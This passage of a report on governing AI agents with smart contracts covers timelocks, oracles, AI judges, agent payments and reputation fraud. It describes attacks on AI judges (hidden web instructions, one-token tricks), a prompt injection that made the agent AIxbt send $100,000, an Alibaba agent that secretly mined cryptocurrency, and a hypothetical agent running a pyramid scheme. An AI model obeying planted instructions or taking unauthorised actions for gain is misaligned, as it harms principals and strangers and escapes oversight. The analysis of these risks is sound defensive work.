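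Arbitrum's council has also had to repair the voting system. In May 2026 it learned of a flaw in the timelock contract. Its notice of the repair, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes a function that could remove the permission to queue proposals. If someone had removed that permission from the bridge that delivers approved proposals, the ordinary way of changing the rules could have stopped working. The council completed the repair about 66 hours after the first warning.

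### A 48-hour timelock and agents that act in minutes

Suppose the twenty firms choose an upgradeable contract. Each vote lasts 24 hours, and an approved change takes effect 48 hours later. At 9 a.m. on Monday, one firm's agent discovers a flaw that lets anyone take all $4,000 in stakes. It proposes corrected code at 10 a.m. The vote closes at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and the correction, if approved, takes effect at 10 a.m. on Thursday.

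The agent has to publish the correction so that the others can review it, but this reveals the flaw. Another agent can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and write an attack. If that takes 30 minutes, the money could be gone by 10:30 on Monday, 71.5 hours before the repair. Keeping the new code secret would avoid this, but then the firms would be voting on code they hadn't seen.

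Now suppose eleven of the firms approve a change that hands the stakes of the other nine to themselves. This is where the timelock should help. An agent can read the new code in minutes, so 48 hours seems generous. But it's only useful if the agent can get its stake out, and a stake has to stay locked long enough for accusations to arrive. If the firms need seven days to trace resold data, they can't let anyone withdraw on two days' notice. For the warning to be worth anything,

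timelock > time to withdraw > time to accuse

If accusations are allowed for seven days, withdrawal might take eight days, and the timelock would have to last nine. An urgent repair would then take ten days, including the vote. The delay would protect the firms from one another, but they would remain exposed to outsiders while it lasted.

People may also respond more slowly than their agents. If an agent needs its principal's approval to withdraw, a 48-hour timelock that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the principal is back at work.

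The best compromise is probably to separate stopping the contract from changing it. Any two of five signers might be able to pause payments within minutes, while new code would still have to wait. Dishonest signers could then interrupt the service but couldn't take the stakes. Madhwal and colleagues describe the lending service Aave doing roughly this in November 2023, when it paused some markets because of a vulnerability and left the recovery to ordinary votes. The pause would have to last at least as long as the repair, which is tolerable if the repair takes three days but much less so if it takes ten.

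The firms could give an AI agent the power to pause the contract, since it could respond at any hour. False alarms would then be the main problem. An agent that checks the contract every minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would shut down the service about once a week.

The real cases show how much the available speeds differ.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Thieves move 6.36 billion dollars out of Binance | about 20 minutes |
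| Tether and Circle freeze 1.8 billion dollars of it | 40 minutes |
| Arbitrum's council completes an emergency upgrade in October 2025 | about 2 hours |
| Sui's validators vote on the Cetus money | 2 days |
| Ethereum reverses the theft from The DAO | 33 days |
| Arbitrum's remaining steps to release the Kelp DAO money | about 35 days |

The two-hour figure comes from the council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). For the last row, Bankless lists a three-day delay before voting, a vote of at least 14 days, an eight-day wait on Arbitrum, about a week to pass the message to Ethereum, and three more days there. The council had seized the money overnight, but returning it under the ordinary rules would take more than a month, even before a US court order complicated the process.

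### When the voters are copies

AI agents might fix one weakness of token votes, which is very low turnout. An agent can read every proposal, including the code, and it costs little to run one for every vote. A careful agent might have noticed the self-destruct function in the Tornado Cash proposal, or spotted the malicious Beanstalk proposal during the day it was public.

Under some voting rules, an owner can gain votes by copying an agent. Under AgentCity's rule of one vote per agent, a firm with twenty agents would outvote nineteen firms with one each. Copying gains nothing when votes are proportional to tokens, because dividing tokens among copies leaves the total the same, but this rule favours the rich. Quadratic voting, a compromise in which votes equal the square root of the tokens, is highly vulnerable to copying. An owner who splits one agent's 100 tokens equally among 100 copies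 goes from 10 votes to 100.

The firms could instead give each principal one vote, however many agents it runs, but somebody would then have to check identities off-chain. Only two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined do this. Most of the DAOs that require registration accept anonymous accounts, which makes it hard to tell whether several accounts belong to the same user.

Agents with different owners may run on the same model, a problem that checking identities wouldn't solve. Suppose fifteen agents judge whether a proposal is safe, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is right about 95 per cent of the time. If all fifteen are copies that read the same text and reason the same way, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. An attacker could also test a misleading proposal on its own copy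 of the model until it found a version that worked, which would then appear to have overwhelming support. If the model's developer released an update, most of the agents might start voting differently on the same day.

### Locking in a bad rule

A group can get stuck with a bad rule even when its contract allows changes. In 11 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the quorum was larger than all the votes that holders had delegated, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated their tokens. Even an active DAO may only narrowly reach its quorum. In December 2026, Arbitrum's token holders voted on releasing the money seized after the Binance theft. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million tokens were in favour and the quorum was 150 million. With 7 per cent fewer votes in favour, the proposal would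 have missed the quorum.

The firms that benefit from a bad rule may also be the ones whose votes are needed to repeal it. Suppose eleven of the twenty firms vote to give themselves 80 queries an hour each and the other nine 13 each, which still fits within the service's limit of 1,000. In the same proposal, they raise the number of votes needed for any future change from eleven to sixteen. To undo this, the nine firms would have to persuade seven of the eleven to give up 30 queries an hour each. Agents could propose, approve and entrench such a rule as fast as the voting period allows, perhaps before their principals knew about the vote.

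A cartel agreement in a contract that nobody can change would be worse still, because no member could switch it off.

Rules that expire are a partial remedy. The contract can check the date at every call and stop applying a rule after a year unless the members renew it, so a rule that has lost its support ends without a vote. But a useful rule may also lapse because too few members vote, so it matters what happens after expiry. The query limit, for example, could fall back to 50 for everyone, which would be much safer than having no limit.

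The contract can also protect the procedure for changing it. If it takes sixteen votes to raise the required majority to sixteen, the eleven firms can still take the extra queries, but only until two of them change sides.

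## Observation of deployed contracts: how outside facts and disputes are settled

The oracle that reports outside facts to a contract can determine who gets the money, even if nobody changes the contract's rules. The richest record of how oracles work in practice comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events and a contract holds the money until an oracle reports the outcome. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) counts 2.37 million such markets on one platform, Polymarket, between November 2022 and September 2026.

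Traders in a typical market bet on a yes-or-no question. A "Yes" share pays 1 dollar if the oracle reports "Yes" and nothing if it reports "No", so a price of 12 cents suggests that traders see about a 12 per cent chance of "Yes".

### Data feeds

A data feed suits facts that many people can look up, such as a price. Several reporters each fetch the price and submit a signed report, and the feed publishes the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted. If seven reporters submit 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 500 dollars, the median is 101, and the false report of 500 does no harm. An attacker would need to control four of the seven reporters to push the median outside the range of the honest reports. Chainlink, the best-known network of this kind, pays its reporters in its own currency.

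Honest reporters can still produce a misleading answer. If they all rely on the same exchange, a mistake there affects every report. Someone can also move the real price for a few minutes, as a trader did in 2022 to take money from the exchange Mango Markets. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the same trick in prediction markets, where traders move a price just before a Chainlink feed settles the bet.

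Feeds can't settle questions that require judgment, such as whether a politician wore a suit. Since 2022, Polymarket has therefore sent many of its questions to UMA, a different kind of oracle.

### Claims that stand unless someone objects

UMA is an "optimistic" oracle, meaning it accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically 750 dollars. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that the objection period lasts two hours to two days. If nobody objects, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back. An objector has to post an equal bond, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses theirs.

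On Polymarket, a second challenge sends the question to a vote, which takes another two to four days. People who have staked UMA's token can vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Voters on the losing side forfeit some tokens to those on the winning side.

This takes few resources because people rarely object. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 voting records from before June 2026, or roughly one for every 700 Polymarket markets, though the two counts cover slightly different periods. In 54 per cent of the votes, the result was "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the question could be answered. The objection procedure seems to handle such mistakes well, but cases in which the voters may be wrong are harder.

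### Contested answers

The table shows four well-known disputes. The sums are trading volumes, which count a share again each time someone sells it, so less money depended on each result.

| Question | Trading volume | Point in dispute | UMA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Ukraine agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025? | About $7 million | Whether any agreement existed yet | Yes |
| Would Volodymyr Zelensky wear a suit before July 2025? | $237 million | Whether his black jacket and trousers were a suit | No |
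| Would the company Strategy sell bitcoin by 31 May 2026? | Over $60 million | Whether a sale counted if the company disclosed it a day late | No |
| Would the US and Iran agree to a permanent peace deal by 15 June 2026? | $177 million | Whether an interim memorandum was permanent, and whether it came in time | Yes |

The Ukrainian case is the clearest failure. Liu and colleagues note that no qualifying agreement existed when voters answered "Yes". One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its guidance but refused to give refunds.

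In the Strategy case, people agreed on the facts but disagreed about how to interpret the question. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and announced the sale on 1 June. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Versions of the question with later deadlines resolved to "Yes" without a dispute.

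The Iranian case depended on the word "permanent". According to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*, the memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Bettors who lost also argue that the formal signing came on 17 June, after the deadline. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that those who bet on "Yes" pointed to earlier statements by both governments. Including markets on the same deal with other deadlines, the total volume was about $479 million.

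Sometimes none of the answers a market allows is right. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 world blitz chess championship. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won, but the market's format allowed only one winner.

Even on-chain facts can lead to disputes, because a blockchain records what leaves a wallet but not who owns it. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a dispute, still open on 6 December, about activity in wallets that the analysis company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor.

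### Voters with money on the answer

UMA lets people vote on questions they have bet on. Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth 1 million dollars and would lose 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000 dollars, for voting with the minority. The voter also holds 50,000 "Yes" shares, which will pay 50,000 dollars if "Yes" wins. Even if the voter believes the true answer is "No", voting "Yes" is profitable if it raises the chance of a "Yes" result by more than 2 percentage points, which a large holder's vote could easily do.

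Such conflicts are common. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the answer. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power. The figures don't show how often voters with a stake changed a result. Disputes are also becoming more frequent, with more than 1,150 in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025.

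UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion", but they can still vote. One prominent voter, known as Scout, defended the practice to the Journal, saying the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, since Liu and colleagues observe that UMA's rewards and penalties may not cover the cost of investigating a difficult question, so a voter with no bet has little reason to study it.

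The Iranian vote shows how hard it is to tell whether large holders influenced the other voters or only agreed with them. One of the losing bettors calculated that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3 per cent of the votes, enough to decide the result, and that all seven chose "Yes". The Block reported during the vote that over 99 per cent of the voting power supported "Yes". If that share held, about 98 per cent of the remaining votes were also for "Yes", so "Yes" would have won without the seven. However, the other voters may have followed the seven, because voters discuss disputes in public before they vote and the penalty for being in the minority gives small holders a reason to follow large ones.

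An attacker could also buy control of a vote. Once the true answer is clear, shares in the wrong answer may cost only a cent or two, but they pay a dollar each if the vote goes the wrong way. Liu and colleagues compared the money still at risk in about 3,000 disputed markets with the value of the tokens needed to control each vote, which they estimated at 65 per cent of the total staked. In 24 markets, the possible gain exceeded the value of those tokens. Buying that many tokens would drive up their price, but an attacker who won the vote would keep them, because UMA has no way to confiscate the stake of a dishonest majority. The main deterrent is that the tokens might lose value after such an attack.

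Liu and colleagues propose a further appeal to trusted reviewers, who could confiscate the stakes of voters who had given an objectively wrong answer. They calculate that rewards of about 480 dollars per dispute would attract enough voters in 99 per cent of the markets that the existing stakes could secure, even if checking the answer cost each voter an average of 4 dollars. Giving the reviewers the final decision makes vote-buying riskier, but it requires people to trust them. The proposal wouldn't have settled what "permanent" meant, because it assumes that each question has one correct answer.

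Polymarket's competitors avoid token votes. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, decides disputes itself under rules that it files with a federal agency. The Defiant reports that Hyperliquid's blockchain validators run automated newsfeed software and settle each question from a source named in advance. Polymarket may change too, as *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was testing a redesign with "modular oracles" in October 2026.

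### Juries drawn by lot

Kleros, which launched on Ethereum in 2018, uses small juries instead of letting every token holder vote. Two parties put money in a contract that names Kleros as the arbitrator. If they disagree, they pay a fee and submit evidence. Kleros then draws jurors, often three, from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake raises the chance of being drawn. The majority decides the case. Jurors who voted with the majority share the fee and take some tokens from those who didn't.

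Kleros relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who can't consult each other tend to choose the answer that seems most obvious to all of them. A juror who expects the others to vote honestly does best to vote honestly too. But nobody checks the verdict against the truth, so if the obvious answer is wrong, a juror who studies the evidence and finds the right one may lose money by voting for it.

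The loser can appeal by paying for a jury with twice as many members plus one, so successive appeals raise the number of jurors from 3 to 7 and then to 15. An attacker who holds 30 per cent of the staked tokens has a 22 per cent chance of getting a majority on a jury of three, 13 per cent on a jury of seven and 5 per cent on a jury of fifteen. Appeals also make bribery more expensive. But they help an attacker who holds more than half the staked tokens, because that attacker is more likely to get a majority on a larger jury.

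### AI judges

An AI model could read the evidence and give a verdict at a much lower cost than a jury. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose using AI models this way in markets where AI agents hire one another. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, is about keeping large groups of agents safe if their combined abilities come to match or exceed those of people.

In the proposal, a smart contract holds the payment and states the terms of a task, including how much computing power the agent may use and which data it must not access. When the agent delivers its work, an AI judge compares the work with the terms and returns "pass" or "fail". The contract pays the agent if the work passes; otherwise it withholds the payment and alerts whoever oversees the market. For high-stakes tasks, the agent must also deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer finds that the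 agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or an insurance pool.

The judge needs more than the finished work to apply some of these terms. A report on office furniture doesn't show whether the agent opened a forbidden database while writing it. Tomašev and colleagues separately recommend tamper-proof logs of what agents do, which would help if the logs were complete. A pass-or-fail judgment also suits some jobs badly. If an agent translates 95 of 100 pages correctly, the judge has to approve full payment or none, unless the contract divides the job into parts.

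Tomašev and colleagues don't test the proposal, but prediction markets provide some evidence about accuracy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a Chainlink Labs experiment in which GPT-4o answered 1,660 Polymarket questions and got 89.3 per cent right overall and 99.7 per cent right on sports results. UMA's own Truth Bot was right 75 per cent of the time overall, partly because it often answered too early, and 99.3 per cent of the time on sports and asset prices. Human proposers on UMA are right 98.2 per cent of the time.

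The human figure isn't a fair comparison, because people can choose which questions to answer and wait until the answer is clear. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would probably do better. The gap between sports and other subjects may persist, because a more capable model would still have to interpret "permanent" when the rules don't define it.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions also doesn't show how well it would resist someone trying to fool it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao, Haolin Liu and colleagues asked language models to grade answers against a known solution. The models often accepted replies that contained only a colon or the phrase "Thought process:". Training a model on such replies made it much more resistant to them. The language-model judge in CT-Bench made few mistakes, but nobody had tried to mislead it.

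An attacker can also target a judge that searches the web by planting a page with hidden instructions for any model that reads it. Tomašev and colleagues say that independent bodies should provide the judges, and that the judges will need protection from manipulation. Using several judges may help if they run on different models, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that letting agents debate can lower their accuracy.

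Some projects are building such oracles anyway. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), a review of the field, mentions Oraichain, a blockchain designed to supply contracts with answers from AI.

### Enforcing the ban on reselling

Rule B forbids the twenty firms' agents to resell data, and each agent has staked 200 dollars. None of the four designs can detect a secret sale, so someone must first find evidence of one. The data service could put a different made-up record into the answers it sends each agent. If agent 7's record turns up in data for sale, agent 7 is the likely source.

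The table compares the designs. The monitoring and jury fees are invented, but the bond is UMA's usual amount, and the price of an AI ruling comes from a benchmark of AI web search that Liu and colleagues cite.

| Oracle | Cost | Delay once there is evidence | Easiest way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three monitoring firms, two of which must agree | $100 a month each, or $3,600 a year | Minutes | The reseller compares its data with another agent's and deletes the made-up record |
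| A claim that stands unless someone objects | Little if nobody objects; otherwise a $750 bond from each side | Up to 2 days, plus 2 to 4 for a vote | An innocent agent gives up its stake to avoid risking the bond |
| A jury of three | $90, then $210 and $450 for appeals | Days, or weeks with appeals | The jurors guess what the others will say and don't study the evidence |
| An AI judge | Up to about 20 cents | Minutes | Someone forges the evidence or hides instructions in it |

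Permanent monitoring would cost almost as much each year as the 4,000 dollars in stakes. It would also require the firms to trust the data service, which knows every agent's made-up record and could frame any agent.

UMA's usual bond of 750 dollars is far too large for a dispute over a 200-dollar stake. Suppose the winner collects half the loser's bond. An innocent agent that objects to an accusation keeps its stake and gains 375 dollars if it wins, but loses both the stake and the bond if it doesn't. Unless it has at least a 57 per cent chance of winning, it does better on average to give up the stake. An agent that is offline during the objection period loses its stake without a hearing.

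With an AI judge, accusations may become too cheap. Suppose an accuser receives the 200-dollar stake of any agent found guilty, and the judge wrongly accepts 10.7 per cent of false accusations, the same as GPT-4o's error rate on Polymarket. A false accusation then brings in 21.40 dollars on average and costs 20 cents. A bond of about 24 dollars, forfeited when an accusation fails, would remove the expected profit. But if the judge accepts forged evidence half the time, the bond would have to be about 200 dollars, and few honest witnesses would risk that much.

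For stakes this small, the most practical arrangement is probably an AI judge whose rulings either side can appeal to a human jury, with the loser paying for the appeal. Only the first jury is worth paying for, because a further appeal to seven jurors would cost more than the stake.

### What the contract still guarantees

Once the oracle has reported, the contract pays automatically, and the loser can't refuse. Polymarket can't override UMA's vote either. The vote in the Ukrainian market was wrong, so the contract followed its code and paid the wrong people.

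A contract can still limit the damage a bad report does. For Rule B, it can restrict who may report, give the accused time to answer, and cap an agent's loss from a false verdict at 200 dollars. If the contract's code can't be changed, nobody can alter these protections during a case.

The value of the guarantee depends on the fact and the money involved. For a football score, the risk of a wrong report is small enough that many principals would accept it. When the outcome depends on the meaning of a word like "permanent", a principal relies mainly on the voters' judgment. An oracle that is safe for a 200-dollar stake may be unsafe for a 100-million-dollar market, because the reward for corrupting it grows with the money at stake, while the cost of buying the voters may stay the same.

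## Observation of AI agents that already use blockchains

DAOs and prediction markets were built mainly for people, but developers have since made blockchain tools specifically for AI agents. Public ledgers show how much agents and their owners use these tools.

### Registries and payments

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard set of Ethereum contracts to help agents decide whether to deal with strangers. It went live on 29 January 2026 and has three parts:

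- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a token, so its owner can sell it.
- The Reputation Registry stores the scores that clients give agents.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and stakes money on the result. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no confirmed registry of this kind on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

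A separate system, x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, handles payments. When an agent's software asks a website for something, the website replies with a price. The software sends back a signed permission to transfer that amount. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the gas, and the website then supplies the data or service. Nearly all payments use USDC, Circle's digital dollar. The blockchain records the transfer but can't make the website deliver. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) adds that the buyer can't verify that the facilitator did its job correctly.

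*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes Google's AP2 as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchase. AP2 also covers payments made without a blockchain, so a limit set by the user may hold only if a merchant or payment company checks it.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, up from a total of about 1,500 in mid-2025. The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes.

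Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, looked more closely at x402 payments on Base. They collected data on 136.7 million payments made over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, and traced where the paying wallets got their money. If one source had funded many wallets that all paid the same recipient, they treated the group as a cluster.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
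|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed cluster | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the payment reaches someone outside any known cluster | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. In one internal cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, and 98 per cent of the money went back to whoever had funded the wallets.

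Such traffic costs its operators almost nothing because facilitators pay the gas, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. A company that holds its customers' money could produce the same pattern, so Ling and colleagues don't claim that every internal cluster represents fake demand. The faster spending that Chainalysis found isn't good evidence of real demand, because an operator that funds hundreds of wallets to generate payments would also spend from them right away.

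Only $188,000 demonstrably went from apparently unrelated buyers to sellers in x402's main catalogue. Ling and colleagues conclude that genuine trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

Even a genuine buyer may be an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. Hodge, of the analysis company TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The looser test required payments that averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required months of activity and either an ERC-8004 registration or more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining trade, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million. The true figure could be higher, because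 an agent that repeatedly buys the same thing at the same price would fail both tests.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far larger total for August 2026. However, it counts every payment with the same technical form, and almost all the money went through a single bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains).

### Spending limits and three mishaps

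A principal can keep its money in a contract and give the agent's key permission to spend only some of it. The permission might cover 20 dollars a day, in USDC only, until the end of the month. When the agent requests a payment, the contract checks the key, the currency, the date and the amount already spent that day. If the payment would exceed the limit, the call fails. The principal can cancel the permission with its own key.

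A simpler method is to put a small allowance in the agent's own wallet, as the developers in Grigera Naón's article do. The agent can't lose more than the balance, but an automatic refill would remove that limit. According to Dune, another payment system, MPP, lets an agent authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each.

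*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes three mishaps that show what these limits can and cannot do.

The first involved an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which meant to tip someone about $100 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but sent tokens worth $450,000. A limit of $500 per payment would have stopped this if it covered every token in the wallet and not just SOL, but a limit in dollars needs an oracle to price each token. A list of approved recipients would have prevented the mistake only by blocking tips to strangers. Slashing would have been useless, because the agent hadn't meant to send so much.

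In the second, an attacker used a command injection, which slips unauthorised instructions into a system, to make the agent AIxbt send $100,000 worth of ether. A daily limit of $500 would have reduced the loss, but an attacker who went unnoticed for ten days could still have taken $5,000. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the theft unless the attacker could also change the list. Requiring a person's signature would have worked if that person had looked at the payment before signing. Checking the agent's signature would not have helped, because the agent sent the money.

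The third incident happened at Alibaba, where researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The company needed controls on its own network to prevent this. A spending limit would not have stopped the agent, because it was using the company's computers to earn money rather than spending any.

Spending limits also mainly protect an agent's own principal. An agent that can spend only 20 dollars a day can still resell the twenty firms' data, so the other firms need a way to punish or exclude it.

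### Fake reputations and new identities

A shared reputation registry could help, but Xiong and colleagues found that the ERC-8004 registry is easy to manipulate. They examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
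| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 7 per cent of the registered agents had a valid file and listed a service. Registrations have since grown quickly. ASPERN's live dashboard, *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, later showed 941,317 registrations, of which 22 per cent had a readable description.

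Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. This test may also flag unrelated reviewers who used the same exchange, so the percentages could be too high. But at least 98.7 per cent of reviews on each blockchain lacked evidence of a real transaction, with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

An agent's owner can't review it from their registered address but can do so from a new one. A single review can also distort an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Using the median would prevent this, but many fake reviews could still distort the result. ERC-8004's designers expect clients to choose which reviewers to count, but this would require systems for rating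 reviewers, which do not exist yet.

Bans are also weaker when a new identity costs little. Suppose the twenty firms catch an agent reselling data and expel it. Its principal can create a new address, load the same model, prompt and memory, and apply again. If the group admits anyone, it can't tell that the new applicant is the old agent. A ban therefore deters no more than the loss of a stake equal to the total cost of starting again, including the business the agent loses until others trust it. If that cost is 5 dollars and reselling brings in 30, a ban won't deter the agent even if it is sure to be caught.

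Groups that distrust newcomers give agents less reason to escape a bad reputation by registering again, but they also hurt honest newcomers. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), long before agents could copy themselves. AgentCity gives newcomers a reputation of 0.5, so an agent whose score has fallen below that would benefit from registering again if the Registrar let it.

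Reputations can mislead clients even without fake reviews. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so someone could buy a well-rated one and run different software under it. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes a purely theoretical system in which agents would stake non-transferable tokens and could lose them for misconduct, with temporary blacklisting for repeat offenders.

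### Making a ban stick

If a group requires a new stake with every registration, copying an agent is no longer free and a banned agent loses money. But stakes large enough to deter serious breaches may exclude most honest agents. Among the agents on Base that Xiong and colleagues could match to x402 payments, the median had received 70 cents in total and the average was $16.74. A $200 stake would make no sense for most of them. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant argued against a compulsory deposit because no single design would suit all the ways people use agents.

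The second remedy is to tie each agent to a legal person, so that a ban applies to the company or individual behind it. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a proposal by GLEIF, the foundation that runs a worldwide system of identity codes for organisations. Its credentials would show which organisation sent an agent, what the agent may do, and for how long. To get around a ban, a firm would have to set up another company or borrow someone else's identity, which is usually harder than creating a new address.

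Verifying identities costs money and reduces privacy, and somebody has to decide whose documents are good enough. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying an agent means for the people it acts for. On a public blockchain, linking a name to an address can reveal every payment the address has made. A registrar could keep the names private and disclose them only after a proven breach, but the members would have to trust the registrar.

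Weaker identity checks may not help enforce bans. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft system that links agents to domain names and public logs. The system can show that an agent belongs to a particular website, but a banned principal could buy another domain for a few dollars.

The third remedy is attestation, in which a protected part of a computer's processor signs a statement identifying the program the computer is running. Attestation works poorly for banning software. A group that banned a program by its hash would also exclude honest firms using the same program, while the offender could evade the ban by changing one character, which would give the program a new hash. Admitting only approved programs works better, because the changed version would not be on the list.

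Attestation requires special hardware, and every update needs a new review. If the agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, attesting the agent's program doesn't establish which model answers. Approved software can still misbehave, as AIxbt did, when someone tricks it.

Validators can check the agent's work instead, but this takes time. One developer in the discussion of *ERC-8004* described a system that allows 24 to 48 hours for challenges, which is far too long for an agent buying a few cents' worth of data. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes a draft standard that would let clients ask for several validators with different operators. This would make the checks harder to corrupt but probably more expensive.

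For the twenty firms, checking each member's legal identity is probably the best choice. They already need to know who is behind each address to enforce the query limit, and there are only twenty of them. Checking identities would be harder in an open market with a million agents.

### Dealing outside the contract

Even an agent with a permanent identity can avoid the rules a group has put into one payment contract by making deals outside that contract. OpenZeppelin (2026) describes x402 and MPP as competing open standards, and MPP can settle payments in ordinary money as well as stablecoins. Agents can also pay by card or bank transfer, or trade services without payment.

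An agent has a strong reason to stay if it needs something it can't get elsewhere. That is why the twenty firms' agents go through the contract to make queries, though not to resell the data.

A locked stake also discourages agents from leaving, at least until they can withdraw it. Reputation discourages the agents that the group most wants to keep, but not those it most needs to control. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of the same agents on different blockchains, so an agent that moves to another blockchain loses the benefit of a good record but also escapes a bad one.

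Card fees can also make it expensive for an agent to leave the blockchain. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a standard American card fee of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, so the fee on a 5-cent purchase would be about six times the price. More than 87 per cent of the x402 payments that Chainalysis counted were for less than 10 cents. But if a seller adds up 1,000 purchases of 5 cents and charges $50 at once, the fee is $1.75, or 3.5 per cent, and the agent has much less reason to stay on the blockchain.

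A group could make leaving harder by locking stakes for longer, but this would also trap agents that have good reasons to go. For example, if eleven of the twenty firms vote to give themselves most of the queries, the other nine need to be able to leave.

### Do smart contracts make agents more dangerous?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new kinds of harm. They imagine a principal that tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, and three properties of blockchains make the scheme hard to stop.

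They call the first problem autonomy. No bank controls the agent's money, and nobody can delete the contract, so it may keep attracting victims after someone has shut the agent down. The second is anonymity, because investigators may be unable to tell which agent wrote the contract, or whether an agent wrote it at all. The third is automaticity. The contract guarantees payment, so strangers can work for the agent without trusting it or knowing what it is. This guarantee makes smart contracts useful for honest trade between strangers, but an agent could also use it to offer a bounty for a crime.

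The argument is plausible, but the three mishaps are weak evidence for it because none involved an agent deploying a contract that harmed other people. Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these crimes already happen on blockchains and only the culprit is new. They reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale, make mistakes, and seek money as a step towards other goals.

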